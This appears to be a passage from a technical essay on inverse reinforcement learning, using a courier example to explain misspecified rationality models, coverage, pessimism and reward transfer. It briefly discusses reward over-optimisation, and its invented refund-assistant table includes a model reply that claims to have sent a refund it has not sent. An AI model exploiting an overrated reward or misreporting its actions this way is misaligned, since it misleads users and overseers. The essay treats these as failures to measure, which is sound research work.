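where s′ is the state that follows a₀. This equation is linear in V, and a few rounds of regression on recorded transitions solve it. The paper's method, GenPQR, also accepts an average over several actions in place of a single reference action.

The result depends on g. In the original two-decision version of the courier's day, suppose the developer states that the reward is 0 for the back street, 1 for any action at the customer's door and 0 for any action in the jam. The method then gives the main road a reward of 0, which is correct for the customer-loving courier. If the developer instead states that the reward is 0 at the door too, the method gives the main road a reward of 0.3. Both answers reproduce the courier's 73%, but the second, like the myopic reward, would still predict 73% after the roadworks.

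Some uses don't require g. The paper proves that using the cloned log-probabilities alone as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. In the courier example, the main road's value is 0.3 higher than the back street's under both this reward and the true one.

GenPQR also requires the developer to know the discount factor and the expert's randomness, and to have records of which states follow the reference action. In simulations with 2,500 recorded trajectories, an older method that learned only from transitions after the reference action had a mean squared error that rose above 4 as the number of actions increased to 40. GenPQR learns from the transitions after every action, and its error stayed below 0.5.

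A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is much harder. The guarantee multiplies the policy estimation error by 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the probability of any action in any state. With 50,000 tokens, p is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least about 224, and offsetting it takes at least 50,000 times as many demonstrations.

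## Check whether the demonstrators are optimal

To learn a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. If the rule is wrong, the learner infers a wrong reward, and more demonstrations reduce only the sampling error. The ε in the bounds so far doesn't include the error from a wrong rule.

### What each theory assumes

Ng and Russell, like Metelli and colleagues, make the strictest assumption, that the expert is exactly optimal. The soft-optimal model allows random mistakes. Boltzmann rationality differs from it only in valuing each action by the reward the expert would collect by acting perfectly from then on. Other theories only limit the size of the mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* adds demonstrators who fall short of the best possible total reward by at most a known amount, and Lazzati and colleagues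 allow a shortfall anywhere in a known range from L to U.

People fit none of these models exactly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even Boltzmann rationality, which allows for imperfect choices, requires a person to estimate the value of every action without error. Human errors also tend to be systematic. For example, behavioural scientists have found that people discount the future steeply at first and then more slowly, and that they often avoid risk, whereas most IRL methods assume a constant discount rate and indifference to risk.

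### A courier who overestimates the traffic

Suppose the courier wants only to reach the customer. The reward is w at the door and 0 elsewhere, with w = 1. The main road still gets the courier there 80% of the time and the back street 50%. After one terrible morning, however, the courier believes that the main road jams 60% of the time. The courier now expects a reward of 0.4 from the main road, less than the 0.5 from the back street, and with λ = 0.3 takes the main road on 42% of mornings instead of 73%.

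An observer who knows the true traffic and assumes the courier is soft-optimal estimates w from the 42%. With these numbers, w equals the logarithm of the odds of taking the main road, which is −0.33, so the courier seems to dislike customers. The estimate's typical sampling error falls from 0.20 after 100 mornings to 0.02 after 10,000, but its distance from the true value stays at 1.33. The fitted reward also reproduces the 42% exactly, so no test of fit on the old records would reveal a problem.

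| What the observer assumes about the courier | What 42% on the main road implies, for w between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | w = 0, because only an indifferent courier would use both roads |
| Soft-optimal, with correct beliefs about traffic | w = −0.33 |
| At most 0.1 a day short of optimal | w between −0.8 and 0.57 |
| At most 0.2 a day short of optimal | Any w |
| Soft-optimal, but expecting jams on 60% of main-road trips | w = 1 |

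Only the last two rows allow the truth, and the fourth allows everything else too.

A demonstrator's limited knowledge causes similar errors. If a third road reaches the customer 95% of the time and the courier has never heard of it, an observer who counts it among the courier's options has to explain why the courier avoids it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that wrong assumptions about a person's options can have catastrophic effects on the learned reward. Pooling records from demonstrators who want different things also causes errors. If one courier takes the main road on 73% of mornings and another, who wants to avoid the customer, takes it on 27%, the pooled records show an even split. A single reward fitted to those records gives w = 0, which describes neither courier.

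### Behaviour and simplicity cannot identify the bias

The observer can't estimate both the courier's belief about jams and the reward from the 42% alone, because it only fixes the product (0.5 − b) · w at −0.1, where b is the believed chance of a jam on the main road. The values b = 0.6 and w = 1 fit, but so do b = 0.2 and w = −0.33, and b = 0.55 and w = 2.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's skill and biases. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, called the policy. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, for instance one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, they conclude that whatever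 a machine then does on the person's behalf, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually handle a surplus of explanations by preferring the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be run to produce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, since they need only the policy and a few more lines of code:

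- a reward of zero, with a planner that outputs the policy regardless;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward;
- the same reward with its sign reversed, with a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward.

Reversing the signs in the true explanation also takes very little code, so describing a courier who wants to reach customers and is fairly good at it takes about as much code as describing one who wants to avoid customers and is consistently bad at it.

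The true explanation of a person's behavior is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences would have to include such facts and decide which of them count as errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the true explanation is longer, and they label this claim a conjecture. The rest of the argument requires only a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

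This ambiguity is worse than the one between loving customers and hating jams. The option of waiting helped settle that one, but observing a person of unknown rationality in more environments may not help, because a suitable planner can explain the new behaviour too.

The paper's own reply is that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A learner could have these assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions, built in. Others have tried to model human error more accurately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews this work and reports that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of behaviour was wrong, and smaller ones as the model improved. Shah and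 colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and met significant practical difficulties.

An employer could also pay the courier a known amount per delivery on a test route, then infer the mistaken belief about jams from the courier's choices. Applying this result to other routes requires assuming that the courier makes the same mistake there, but that is a modest assumption when the alternative is knowing nothing about the planner.

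I read the theorem as a warning that a learner can't infer human rewards from behavior alone. It also needs assumptions about how rational people are, which every real project makes.

But the demonstrations cannot be used to test the assumption the project adds, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the learned reward becomes useless.

### Which errors the common models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong. They assume unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part. They ask whether the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and also apply a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

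| What the learner assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal expert | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | If the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | Only if the learner's sole error is the value of λ |
| Soft-optimal expert | No simple condition | Only if the learner's sole error is the value of λ |

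The courier example illustrates the Boltzmann condition. If the courier expects jams on 30% of main-road trips instead of the true 20%, they still take the main road on 66% of trips. The inferred w is 0.67, which is too small but has the right sign. If the courier expects jams on 60% of main-road trips, they take the worse road more often, and the sign flips. An error in λ is harmless here, because an observer who assumes half the true λ infers half the true w. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses the same parameter for comparisons, treating people's choices as noisier where bias is likely.

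The condition is plausible for written answers when writers make different mistakes, but it fails when most of them share a misconception, because the most common answer is then wrong.

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transitions. For example, suppose a reward function gives +99 for entering a certain square and −100 for leaving it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel, so the square has no effect on behaviour. With a factor of 0.98, the later penalty is worth only −98 on entry, so every visit appears to be worth +1. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand would also multiply this difference by a thousand, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can hide a large error in the reward.

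A developer who scores whole responses doesn't need a discount factor and knows exactly how each token changes the text. But the transitions that matter are the ones the demonstrator believes in, and those beliefs can be wrong. The courier who overestimates traffic jams makes this kind of error, as does a support agent who misjudges how customers will react to a refusal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large the error can get. Their distance between rewards runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the discount factor or transitions are even slightly wrong, no behavioural model they consider can guarantee a distance below 0.5. If the demonstrator's policy differs slightly from the one the model predicts, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly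 with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1.

Nearly indifferent demonstrators explain the second result. With λ = 0.3, a courier with w = 0.01 takes the main road on 50.25% of mornings, and one with w = −0.01 takes it on 49.75%. The two rewards are at distance 1, but a bias of half a percentage point makes one courier's choices match the other's. Even without bias, telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 295,000 mornings by Hoeffding's inequality. Reversing the inferred sign of w for a courier who takes the main road on 73% of mornings would take a far larger bias.

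The result is therefore a worst case, like the sample bounds, and the distance is severe because it ignores scale. Choosing the wrong road for a courier with w = 0.01 loses only 0.003 a day. The danger is greater if a developer rescales the learned reward before training on it, because that turns a weak preference, possibly with the wrong sign, into a strong one. The authors suggest that restricting the class of rewards may soften these results, as long as the true reward stays in the class.

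Demonstrators who are still learning the task give even less information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if all we know is that their average loss shrinks towards zero with practice, their behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each state. To find out how strongly they prefer it, we need a further assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality.

### Worse demonstrators can narrow the set of rewards

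A demonstrator with a known limit on their mistakes can add information that an optimal expert can't. Suppose an optimal courier always takes the main road, so any w from 0 to 1 fits. A second courier always takes the back street, and we know that this loses at most 0.1 reward a day. The loss is 0.3w, so w can be at most 0.33.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* proves that, in general, an extra demonstrator shrinks the feasible set only by acting differently from the optimal expert, and shrinks it more when the known limit on its mistakes is small. If the second courier also took the main road, or if the limit were 0.5, we would learn nothing from the second courier. An upper limit on mistakes still leaves the zero reward in the set. The range that Lazzati and colleagues use excludes the zero reward if L is above zero, because it requires the demonstrator to fall short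 by at least L.

This information costs more human time. With suboptimal experts, the number of questions depends on ε even when the transitions are known, because the limits involve how often these experts take each action. On some problems, a learner needs on the order of

q²S · log(1/δ)/(ε²π_min)

answers from each of them, where π_min is the smallest probability with which they play their actions and q, which must be below 1, is the largest allowed shortfall divided by π_min. For 100 states, a shortfall of 0.05, π_min = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 75,000 answers, leaving out constants.

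### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far they fall short of the best possible total reward, and the learner keeps only the reward functions consistent with every bound.

For the courier with exaggerated fears, a declared bound of 0.2 a day allows every w from −1 to 1. A second courier, who takes the main road on 73% of mornings, has a bound of 0.1. That rules out any w below about −0.46, because under such a reward the courier's mistakes would exceed the bound. Together, the two couriers leave w between about −0.46 and 1.

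Maximum-entropy IRL, which fits one soft-optimal reward to everyone's records, can go badly wrong on such data. The paper proves this with a single choice between two actions. For example, suppose one courier takes the main road 99% of the time and two others always take the back street. A fit that treats all three as equally random, with λ = 1, gives the back street a reward 0.71 higher than the main road. If instead the first courier has a declared bound of 0.01 and the others have bounds too loose to matter, no reward consistent with the bounds favours the back street by more than about 0.01.

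Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and it shrinks the set whenever the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than the largest loss that any remaining reward assigns to them. The paper measures success by the gap, which is the most that the policy that is best under the true reward could lose under any remaining reward. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the entries of a reward to be non-negative and sum to 1, and they prove two limits on the gap.

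The first limit, which uses near-optimal data, is that the gap is at most a demonstrator's declared bound plus the distance between that demonstrator's behaviour and the best policy's. The same holds for a weighted mixture of demonstrators. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the share of time spent on each state-action pair. A demonstrator who spends 5% of the time differently from the best policy is at distance 0.1, so with a declared bound of 0.02 the gap is at most 0.12.

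The other limit requires varied demonstrators instead. To guarantee a gap of at most g, each reward under which the best policy would fall short by more than g must be ruled out by some demonstrator. Under some reward r′ that does fit the best policy, this demonstrator's shortfall must be within g of their declared bound. Switching from r′ to the bad reward must also increase the best policy's lead over the demonstrator. Under the bad reward, the demonstrator then trails the best policy by more than the bound minus g, and the best policy itself falls short by more than g. The demonstrator's total shortfall therefore exceeds the declared bound, which rules out the bad reward.

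This condition is hard to meet. If a reward is positive only for an action the best policy never takes, the best policy gets zero reward and can't outperform any demonstrator, so no demonstrator can meet the condition for that reward. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a gap smaller than the largest share of discounted time that any policy could spend on such an action. On the grid in the paper's experiments, a policy could spend about 60% of its discounted time standing still near the centre, so g would have to be at least about 0.6.

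Varying the demonstrators can also help only so much, whatever argument is used. Every demonstrator's bound allows a constant reward with a little of that reward mixed in, but under this mixture the best policy loses as much as the smallest declared bound. If every bound is 0.1, the gap on that grid is at least 0.1, however many demonstrators there are.

### What the experiments found

The case for variety therefore rests mainly on the experiments, which test one of the remaining rewards but not the worst one. The method picks the remaining reward under which the demonstrators, on average, beat a poor baseline policy by the most.

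The first test was a 20×20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew how to use only some of the portals and supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The table shows how much the best policy would lose under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
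| Each knows one different portal | Intersected bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Intersected bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |

In the first two rows, none of the demonstrators is close to optimal, and the improvement comes from covering more portals. A constant reward would have zero error on this measure, so the low errors are informative only because the selection rule excludes rewards under which the demonstrators and the baseline have equal value.

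The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to five tools, such as add and divide. Each of five synthetic demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. Kim and colleagues then checked how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Their method averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that random scoring would give.

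The language-model result is weaker evidence than the grid result. The baseline answers used the placeholder for every tool, so the selection rule directly rewards avoiding the placeholder. Human writers' errors have no marker that is this easy to detect.

Both tests also set every declared bound to 0.1, but in practice someone has to supply the bounds. A bound that is too large allows nearly everything, while one that is too small can exclude the truth. For example, the fearful courier's real shortfall is 0.175 a day, so a declared bound of 0.1 excludes w = 1. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a declared bound is a normative assumption about how irrational the demonstrator is, which the demonstrations can't reveal.

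### Signs that the assumption is wrong

A wrong reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly, so the useful evidence about whether the demonstrators are optimal comes from other data or from comparing parts of the data with each other.

One warning sign is a learned reward that scores worse answers above better ones. To check for this, a developer can collect pairs of responses where one is indisputably better and count how often the reward scores that response higher. With 200 pairs, random scoring would land within about 7 percentage points of 50% most of the time, so a rate like 32% suggests a systematic error.

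Another sign is an error that stays flat as data accumulate. Sampling error should roughly halve when the number of demonstrations quadruples. The error of maximum-entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, which suggests that its model of the demonstrators was wrong. This check also needs an outside measure of the error, such as the pairs above.

With declared bounds, the learner may find no reward that satisfies them all. If the reward is a neural network, the penalties for violating the bounds then stay above zero however long training runs. Either some bound is too tight or the network cannot represent a reward that fits. Satisfying every bound proves little if the bounds are loose.

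Developers can also fit separate rewards to different writers, or to each writer's early and late work. Differences larger than sampling error indicate disagreement, learning or fatigue, all of which a pooled fit would average away. If the task involves a discount factor, refitting with a slightly different value is another easy test. If the ranking of policies changes much, the inferred reward is sensitive to the discount factor, which nobody knows precisely.

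The most direct test is to correct the suspected mistake and watch what people do. If showing the courier the true traffic figures raises their use of the main road from 42% of mornings to 73%, they were avoiding it because of a mistaken belief about jams, not a dislike of customers. Similarly, a developer can show writers a fact they seem to have missed and ask them to revise their answers.

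## Check coverage: states the demonstrators never reach

Demonstrations by people who do a task well contain few examples of doing it badly. But a learned reward has to score everything the trained model does, including behaviour that no demonstrator showed. Coverage is the extent to which the data represent the states the learned policy will reach and the actions it will take. Poor coverage can make a reward useless even if every demonstrator was optimal.

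### The concentrability coefficient

The usual measure of coverage compares the policy that produced the data with a target policy, whose behaviour the learner needs to judge. For each stage, state and action, we divide how often the target policy takes that action there by how often the data policy does. Zhao and colleagues add up these ratios and divide by HS, the number of stages times the number of states, to get the single-policy concentrability coefficient, C\*. This coefficient is infinite if the target policy ever takes an action at a stage and state where the data policy never takes it.

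The table gives the coefficient for two target policies in the courier's original two-decision day, modified so that the second stage has only one action.

| Share of recorded mornings on the back street | C\* for always taking the main road | C\* for always taking the back street |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 17.2 |
| 0% | 0.50 | Infinite |

In the second row, the ratio for taking the back street is 1/0.01 = 100. The ratios for the door and the jam are 0.6 and 2.5. The three ratios total 103, and dividing by 6 gives 17.2. If a bound is proportional to C\*, judging the back street from these records takes 34 times as many mornings as judging the main road. Some older analyses use the largest ratio, here 100, instead of the average.

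### Good demonstrations contain few mistakes

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 written answers and none of them contains an invented citation. With 95% confidence, the writers invent citations in fewer than 0.03% of their answers. If the trained model invents them in 30% of its answers, the ratio of the model's rate to the writers' rate is at least 1,000. The learned reward for an invented citation then depends on how the network generalises from answers without any.

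The absence of a behaviour from the data is weak evidence that people dislike it, because nearly every possible answer is missing, including excellent ones. If the writers are exactly optimal, an answer they never wrote can't be better than the ones they wrote, but it could be just as good or disastrous. Comparisons can cover bad answers directly if someone includes them among the pairs.

### Lower the reward where data are thin

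Zhao and colleagues designed a method for learning from a fixed dataset with uneven coverage, which someone other than the expert may have produced. At each recorded state, the expert either gives the action they would take or says whether they would ever choose the recorded action.

The method uses the formula for feasible rewards, which turns any choice of V (the expected total reward from each state) and G (the loss from each action the expert never plays) into a reward that explains the expert's behavior. Zhao and colleagues call this function the reward mapping. To measure the error in an estimated mapping, they put the same V and G into the estimated and true mappings and compare the resulting rewards using the measure described earlier, which averages over the states the target policy visits. The error is the largest difference over all stages and all choices of V and G.

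Suppose a trainee courier's 100 recorded mornings include 96 on the main road and 4 on the back street, and the expert says they would always take the main road. With the V and G that correspond to a reward of 1 at the customer's door, the main road is worth 0.8 and the back street 0.5. All four back-street mornings happen to end in a jam, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The learner then estimates that the back street never reaches the customer, so the formula gives a reward of 0.5 for driving down it to keep its value at 0.5. In the real city, a courier trained on this reward would collect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 on the back street and 0.8 on the main road, and would wrongly choose the back street.

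The remedy is pessimism, in which the method subtracts a penalty from every entry of the reward, with larger penalties where there are fewer records. A simplified penalty is the 95% margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which is 0.68 for 4 mornings and 0.14 for 96. The back street is then worth 0.32 and the main road 0.66, so the courier correctly chooses the main road.

This works because the penalties are large enough that, with high probability, the lowered reward never exceeds the true reward. The trained policy therefore collects at least as much true reward as lowered reward. Because it was trained to maximise the lowered reward, it also collects at least as much of it as the best policy under the true reward would. That best policy loses little to the penalties if the data cover it well. The data therefore only have to cover good behaviour, and the penalties steer the learner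 away from poorly covered behaviour.

A developer worried about invented citations would want this penalty, but it applies equally to an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind. The method also has to count how often each action appears in each state, which is only possible if states recur.

### The offline bound and its lower bound

For small ε, the method needs a number of episodes of order

H⁴S²C\*/ε²

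to estimate the reward mapping for every V and G at once, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 10 decisions, ε = 0.1 and C\* = 1, that is 10 billion episodes. For a single V and G, one factor of S disappears and the figure falls to about 100 million. If the records are the expert's own trajectories and the expert's policy is also the target, the order is H³S²/ε², or a billion episodes.

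Zhao and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least order

H²SC\* · min(S, A)/ε²

episodes on some problem. With 4 actions, that is 4 million, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 2,500 in this example. They match only when there are at least as many actions as states, and even then only up to a factor of H² and logarithms. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could replace min(S, A) with S.

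They conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. When the reward is known, learning a good policy from a fixed dataset also depends on C\*, and pessimistic methods need a similar number of episodes. IRL estimates must hold for every V and G at once, which multiplies the number of episodes by at most about S. The comparison applies to tabular problems and covers only the number of episodes. The guarantee holds for each V and G, so the learner can't use it to identify which of them belong to the expert.

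### What a fixed dataset can establish

Coverage also limits what a learner can find out even with unlimited data. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) relaxes the definition of the feasible set. It requires only that the expert collect the highest possible total reward from the start, so what the expert would do in states they never reach no longer matters. The set still depends on where the actions the expert doesn't try would lead, so if the records never show those actions, no amount of data can determine the set.

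They prove that two other sets can be learned. The smaller contains the rewards that make the expert optimal wherever the untried actions might lead, and the larger contains those that do so for at least one possible outcome of those actions. The true feasible set lies between them, and no learnable sets bound it more tightly.

Suppose the expert courier always takes the main road, which reaches the customer 80% of the time. The back street leads either to the customer or into a traffic jam.

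| Candidate reward | Nobody has recorded the back street | The back street is known to reach the customer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the door | Undecided | Feasible |
| −1 at the door | Undecided | Not feasible |
| 1 at the door, toll of 0.2 on the back street | Feasible | Feasible |
| 1 at the door, bonus of 0.1 for the back street | Undecided | Feasible |
| 1 at the door, bonus of 0.9 for the back street | Not feasible | Not feasible |

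Without records of the back street, the learner can't rule out that the courier dislikes reaching customers and avoids that street because it always leads to them.

In the first column, the only reward that is certainly feasible gives the back street less than the main road. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the records come only from a deterministic expert, a reward that is certain to be feasible can never favour an untried action. The untried action might lead to the same places as the expert's action, and then only the immediate reward could explain the expert's choice. This restriction makes IRL much like behavioural cloning. Learning where an untried action leads can remove the restriction, as the fourth row shows.

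PIRLO estimates a smaller and a larger set of rewards, and applies pessimism to these sets instead of to individual rewards. It shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one until, with high probability, the true set of feasible rewards lies between them. A developer can use it to classify a reward from any source as feasible, infeasible or undecided. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on how rarely the expert visits the rarest state and action, not on the accuracy required. If the probability of that visit is 1%, about 300 trajectories are enough at 95% confidence, leaving out constants and logarithms. The amount of other data, which shows where actions lead, must grow with the accuracy required.

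When a language model writes a single response, the learner knows what text each token leads to, so this source of uncertainty disappears. The rewards of answers the demonstrators never wrote remain uncertain, because knowing an answer's text isn't enough to know what people would think of it.

### Optimising a reward hard

Training a model on a learned reward moves its responses away from the data that shaped the reward. Suppose the reward is wrong by 0.01 on average over responses from a model cloned from the writers. If the trained model produces no response more than C times as often as the cloned model does, the reward's average error on the trained model's responses is at most 0.01 · C.

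The value of C depends on how hard the developer optimises. Drawing 16 responses from the cloned model and keeping the one with the highest reward makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so the average error is at most 0.16. Reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty for departing from the cloned model. If the penalty has strength β and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response up to exp(1/β) times as likely. That is about 28 times for β = 0.3 and 22,000 times for β = 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the limit on the error is useless. The errors also tend to matter more as training continues, because training favours the responses that the reward overrates. This is called reward over-optimisation.

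### Moving a reward to a new setting

Two things can go wrong when a developer uses a reward in a new environment. The first is that the new environment leads the model into states that the old data covered thinly. Zhao and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case, but the number of episodes it requires is proportional to the largest ratio of visits in the new environment to visits in the old data. Suppose roadworks cut the main road's chance of reaching the customer from 80% to 20%. A courier who always takes that road now ends up in a jam 80% of the time instead of 20%, so the ratio is 4.

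The second problem is that several rewards explain the old behaviour but lead to different behaviour in the new environment. More data from the old environment can't fix this, but data from a second environment can help. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), gives a condition that a computer can check. They arrange the transition probabilities and discount factors of two environments in one matrix with 2S columns. Two soft-optimal experts with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1.

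Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when a problem includes a variable that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A courier's choice of road doesn't change the weather, so whether the courier likes rain never affects behaviour. This matters only when a new setting gives the agent some influence over the variable. For example, a single written answer can't change the mood in which a user asked the question, so we can't learn from such answers how much people value arriving in a good mood, but an assistant that talks to the same user every day can affect that mood.

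The rank condition also assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which two environments meet the condition but a reward with the wrong sign explains both experts almost perfectly. The same can happen with the courier. Suppose that in one city both roads reach the customer equally often, and that in a second city one road is better by one percentage point. With λ = 0.3, a courier who loves customers takes the better road on 50.8% of mornings in the second city, and one who hates them takes it on 49.2%. By Hoeffding's inequality, telling the two apart takes about 27,000 mornings, compared with 35 if the roads differ by 30 points. In a third city, where one road always reaches the customer and the other always jams,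 a learner who got the sign wrong would take the jammed road on 97% of mornings.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour there unchanged, and the angle measures how different the two sets are, apart from the constant they always share. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, a policy trained on it in any other environment loses at most

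ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ/2)),

where θ is the angle and c depends on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° means that ε̂ has to be about 90 times smaller for the same guarantee. Their algorithm needs demonstrations in proportion to 1/ε̂², so this takes about 8,000 times as many.

The constant c can be tiny. For 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, an entropy weight of 1 and rewards whose absolute entries sum to at most 1, their formula multiplies ε̂ by at least 6 × 10²⁴, even at the best possible angle. This is a worst case, and they leave open when the constants can be improved. In their grid experiments, they varied the strength of a wind that blew north for one expert and east for the other. A stronger wind gave a larger angle and a learned reward that worked better in two new environments.

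With only one expert, transfer is guaranteed only to similar environments. Both results depend on soft-optimal experts or a similar form of randomness. An exactly optimal expert reveals only which action is best, and comparable guarantees are expected to be difficult without restricting the rewards.

### Choosing the environments

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. In their setup, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then asks for demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most about the weights that are still uncertain.

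The loss in a new environment provably has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias from reward directions that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments. This bias doesn't shrink with n, and only a different set of training environments can reduce it.

In the maze experiments, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the environments did with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals, where the expert's random wandering showed that no reachable square was better than another.

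Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 environments not used in training. The table gives the worst loss after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Trained on evenly varied environments | Trained on unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling through all the environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
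| Behavioural cloning in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

IRL did worse than cloning when both learned from a single environment. The learned reward transferred better than the cloned policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although a reward is expected to transfer better in general. These experiments used at most 49 states and 5 actions.

For single written answers, a developer can mainly vary the prompt. If length and number of facts always rise together in the demonstrations, the developer can ask for one-sentence answers that contain many facts to separate the two features.

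### When one reward must be chosen

Often a developer can't collect more data and has to pick one reward from the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they choose. Best-case methods accept any reward that fits the demonstrations. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest loss across all the rewards that fit, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. Average-case methods, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, minimise the average loss.

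Minimising the average loss is equivalent to training on the average reward, or centroid. The average needs a bounded set of rewards, but limiting every entry to between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, which treats policies equally and gives simple formulas. For an exactly optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for other actions there. In states missing from the data, their algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1/A, where A is the number of actions. If the expert visits 100 states and reaches the rarest in 1% of trajectories, about 760 trajectories are enough to recover this centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

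For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is the log-probability of each action. This is the myopic reward up to scale, so it fails after the roadworks in the same way. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every arrow key in their grid simulations, the trained policies mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. The centroid is therefore a principled default for a developer with no other information, but it does not recover the expert's goal.

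### Estimating coverage in a project

In a project with a limited set of situations, such as an assistant that handles refund requests, a developer can estimate coverage directly.

1. List the situations and kinds of reply that matter, including replies the model should never give.
2. Count how often each combination occurs in the demonstrations.
3. Train a first model on the learned reward, run it in a test environment, and count the same combinations.
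4. Divide the second set of frequencies by the first. Where the demonstrations contain no examples, use 3/n as the demonstrators' frequency, which is the 95% upper limit after n demonstrations.
5. Collect demonstrations or expert judgements where the ratio is high, or lower the reward there. Then retrain and count again, because the new model will behave differently.

Suppose the developer has 5,000 recorded conversations and obtains these invented figures.

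| Reply | Demonstrators | First model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a valid refund | 40% | 42% | 1.05 |
| Asks for a photo | 12% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Offers a voucher in place of the refund | 0.2% | 8% | 40 |
| Claims to have sent a refund that it has not sent | None | 3% | At least 50 |

These four replies are better examined one by one, because an average would hide the difference between them. The ratio for a category is also an average over the replies in it, so at least one reply has a ratio that high or higher, and splitting the category more finely can reveal gaps in coverage.

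### Why open-ended text has no direct estimate

Counting fails when no state recurs, because almost every answer the model produces will be missing from the demonstrations. The estimated ratio would then be infinite whether the model writes well or badly.

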